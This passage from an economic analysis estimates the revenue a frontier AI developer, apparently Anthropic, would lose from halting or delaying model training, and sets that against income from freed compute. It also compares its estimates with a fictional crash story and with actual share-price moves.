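If the gap is two quarters and revenue keeps growing at the third quarter's 47%, *g* would be about 2.2 and the share of the loss recovered would fall from half to 23%. 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), a Chinese market report, cites an analysts' consensus of $21.8 billion for Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue, which would be slower growth of 29%. Over two quarters at that pace, the offsets would recover 30% of the loss.

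### When every later model is late too

Stopping all capabilities research frees far more compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, so research took 60% of the two combined. By 2026 the share was probably closer to two-thirds. If *f* is two-thirds, a *q* of 0.3 is enough to break even on one late model.

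But a complete stop would delay more than one model, since each builds on the research behind the one before. If the whole series slips by a time *D*, revenue that would have followed a path *R*(*t*) follows *R*(*t* − *D*) instead. The loss is the area between the two curves:

loss = ∫ [*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t* − *D*)] d*t*.

It is more realistic to hold revenue at its starting level for the length of the delay, *D*, and then let it follow the old path than to shift the whole curve later by *D*. The shifted curve would start at the revenue of some time before the halt, but sales would not drop back to that level just because a new model failed to appear. Over a fixed number of years, the developer then earns its starting income for an extra *D* and misses the last *D* of the old path, when it would have earned most.

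One example is a developer near Anthropic's size, with annualized revenue of $80 billion on the day its first delayed model should have gone on sale. Without the halt, that figure would have risen by $5 billion a month, roughly the pace from July to October 2026, and the developer would have taken in $510 billion over three years. Assuming steady growth may be too cautious in the short run, since the analyst Jeff Pu, cited by 金融界, expected a rise of about 10%, or $8 billion, in November alone. It may be too generous later because, as Ehsan points out, Anthropic warns in its filing that growth could slow sharply.

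A developer that catches up is also assumed to close the gap steadily, over a period as long as the delay. Where customers leave for good, each month of the halt is assumed to cost 1% of all revenue after the delay. The companies in Menlo Ventures' survey changed suppliers at about that rate in an ordinary year, so the halt would roughly double the normal losses.

| | Six weeks | Six months | Eighteen months |
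|---|---|---|---|
| **Revenue lost over three years** | | | |
| Developer catches up, no customers leave for good | $0.8 billion | $15 billion | $135 billion |
| Developer catches up, some customers leave for good | $7.7 billion | $42 billion | $181 billion |
| Developer never catches up, no customers leave for good | $20 billion | $83 billion | $203 billion |
| Developer never catches up, some customers leave for good | $27 billion | $106 billion | $236 billion |
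| **Income from freed compute** | | | |
| One run stopped (*f* = 10%, *q* = 1) | $0.9 billion | $4 billion | $12 billion |
| All capabilities research stopped (*f* = two-thirds, *q* = 0.5) | $3.1 billion | $13 billion | $40 billion |

A developer that catches up after a halt loses very little if the halt is short and a great deal if it is long. An eighteen-month halt is 13 times as long as a six-week one, but the loss is about 170 times as large because the developer falls further behind and takes longer to catch up. Income from the freed compute rises only in proportion to the length of the halt. If all capabilities research stops, that income is nearly four times the loss from a six-week halt, 89% of the loss from a six-month halt, and 30% of the loss from an eighteen-month halt.

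If the developer never catches up, even a six-week halt costs it $20 billion, because every model for three years reaches the market six weeks late. In that case, offsetting income recovers 15% to 20% of the loss if all training stops, however long the halt lasts, and about 5% if only one run stops. For a short halt, whether the developer catches up matters far more than the price it gets for its idle chips.

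Lost customers also add a lot to the loss from a short halt, because the developer goes without their spending for the rest of the three years. For a developer that otherwise catches up, they raise the six-week loss from $0.8 billion to $7.7 billion. The assumed rate of 1% a month is probably too high for a six-week halt, more plausible for six months, and perhaps too low for eighteen.

The figures for freed compute are less reliable for longer halts than for short ones, because they are calculated as if the developer's compute stayed at its starting size, while Anthropic's is growing quickly.

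### The assumptions behind the optimistic and pessimistic views

The table attributes all growth to better models. If half of it came from slow adopters who would have signed up anyway, the losses from delay would halve. A six-month stop on all research would then cost a developer $7.5 billion if it caught up and lost no customers, and its freed chips would earn $13 billion. Under these assumptions the developer would gain $5.5 billion from the halt, a better result than even optimists about a halt predict.

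The pessimistic case assumes that all growth comes from better models, that the gap stays open, and that customers leave. The same six months then cost $106 billion, and the same $13 billion from freed chips recovers about an eighth of that. Both cases assume the same chips and prices, and differ only in why sales were growing before the halt and what happens to them afterward.

Anthropic's argument against pausing alone assumes something close to the pessimistic case. A developer that loses first place for good never closes the gap shown in the table, while one that regains first place with its next release is closer to the case in which it catches up.

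A developer with enough chips might catch up with a competitor after a halt. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If the two started level and the American company stopped for six months, it would catch up just under seven months after resuming. It would still be behind where it would have been without the halt, and it would have no such advantage over another American developer with as many chips.

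A halt that applied to every American developer would keep more customers from leaving but would lower *q*. In a long halt, the developer would gain more from the customers it kept than it would lose from the lower *q*. At eighteen months, keeping the customers who would have left is worth $34–46 billion in the table, about as much as all the income from the freed compute.

Anthropic's actual delay is much milder than any of the complete stops, because its research continues. Suppose its later products are two and a half days late, in line with Lifland's median for dangerous capabilities, and its next model is the full six weeks late. The delay to the later products would then cost about $1.2 billion in lost sales over three years. The delay to the next model would cost another $1.9 billion if that model would have raised revenue by 20%, for a total of about $3 billion. The freed chips could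 bring in at most $0.9 billion, or 30% of the loss, and only if researchers used none of them. But researchers need chips for the experiments that keep the later products nearly on time, so Anthropic can't have both the full $0.9 billion and the short delay.

A waiting period would recover none of the loss it causes. Research carries on with older models, so the wait frees no compute and *f* is zero. Lifland estimates that a permanent 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by two weeks. If it delayed all later products by as much, the developer would lose about $7 billion over three years. But the milestones in these forecasts are not products, and a company's sales may not slip by the same number of days.

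### Estimates by other people

No one appears to have published a monetary estimate of what a halt would cost a frontier developer. The published figures mostly measure delay to AI capabilities. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead", but he gives no amounts.

Parrack comes closest to estimating how much time a developer would lose by slowing down, and suggests that it may lose none. He defines pacing as deliberately running research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI, and argues that this could prevent setbacks that take longer than the slowdown itself. He says that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

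Avoiding a later setback shortens *D*. If a six-week halt had an even chance of preventing a six-week interruption later, the expected delay would be three weeks, and the $20 billion loss for a developer that never catches up would fall to about $10 billion. However, the developer is certain to incur the delay and may not avoid the setback. Parrack also writes about the United States as a whole, not a single company.

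Anthropic could make a much better estimate than any outsider. It could calculate *f* from its records of computing jobs and estimate a range for *u* from sales after earlier launches. It could learn *q* by offering some of the freed capacity to customers who had reached their limits and seeing what they paid for.

### An imagined crash and a real rise

*Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, a fictional news story posted online in 2026, imagines how investors would react if Anthropic stopped training new models, set no date for resuming, and kept its products on sale. Analysts in the story predict that the company's privately traded shares will lose 50–70% of their value, or $150–250 billion. Nvidia's shares fall 8.3%, and companies with ties to AI lose more than $800 billion in two days.

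Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher when it announced an actual delay, Nolan reported. They closed nearly 16% higher, adding about $190 billion to the company's value, according to 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*. Nvidia gained 1.4% and Alphabet 7.4%.

This doesn't show that the story's prediction failed, because the story describes an open-ended stop to all new training, while Anthropic put off only one run. The reasons also differ. In the story, the company has found that its safety techniques don't work well enough on its latest model, which would worry investors about its existing products and new regulation, regardless of any lost sales. Amodei said that no incident prompted the real delay.

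Nobody calculated the imagined fall of half to 70% either. On the $380 billion valuation mentioned in the story, that would be $190–266 billion, which doesn't quite match the story's dollar figures. A large fall would not be absurd, though. In the table's harshest case, an eighteen-month halt costs 46% of three years' revenue, and a halt with no end date could cost more. But a company's value also depends on profits well beyond three years, so the two percentages are only loosely comparable.

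The real rise has too many other possible causes. Anthropic's shares had already gained 10.98% on the Friday before the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Parekh reports that they had fallen below their $83 offering price earlier that week, and 정 suggests that some buyers were taking advantage of the low price. The Nasdaq rose 1.45% on the day. 金融界 attributed the early gains to rumours of strong November revenue and to Pu's forecast, and didn't mention the delay. Investors may also have welcomed the extra caution, as 정 reports some believed, but that effect can't be separated from the others using the share price alone.

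Even without other news, the share price would have been a poor measure of such a small halt. A loss of $3 billion is about 0.2% of Anthropic's value before trading began that Monday, and the worst six-week loss in the table, $27 billion, is about 2%. Either would be hard to see in the price of a share that had risen 11% and then 16% on consecutive trading days. Anthropic's sales around the time the delayed model should have launched will be more informative, especially if no rival launches a better model in the same weeks.
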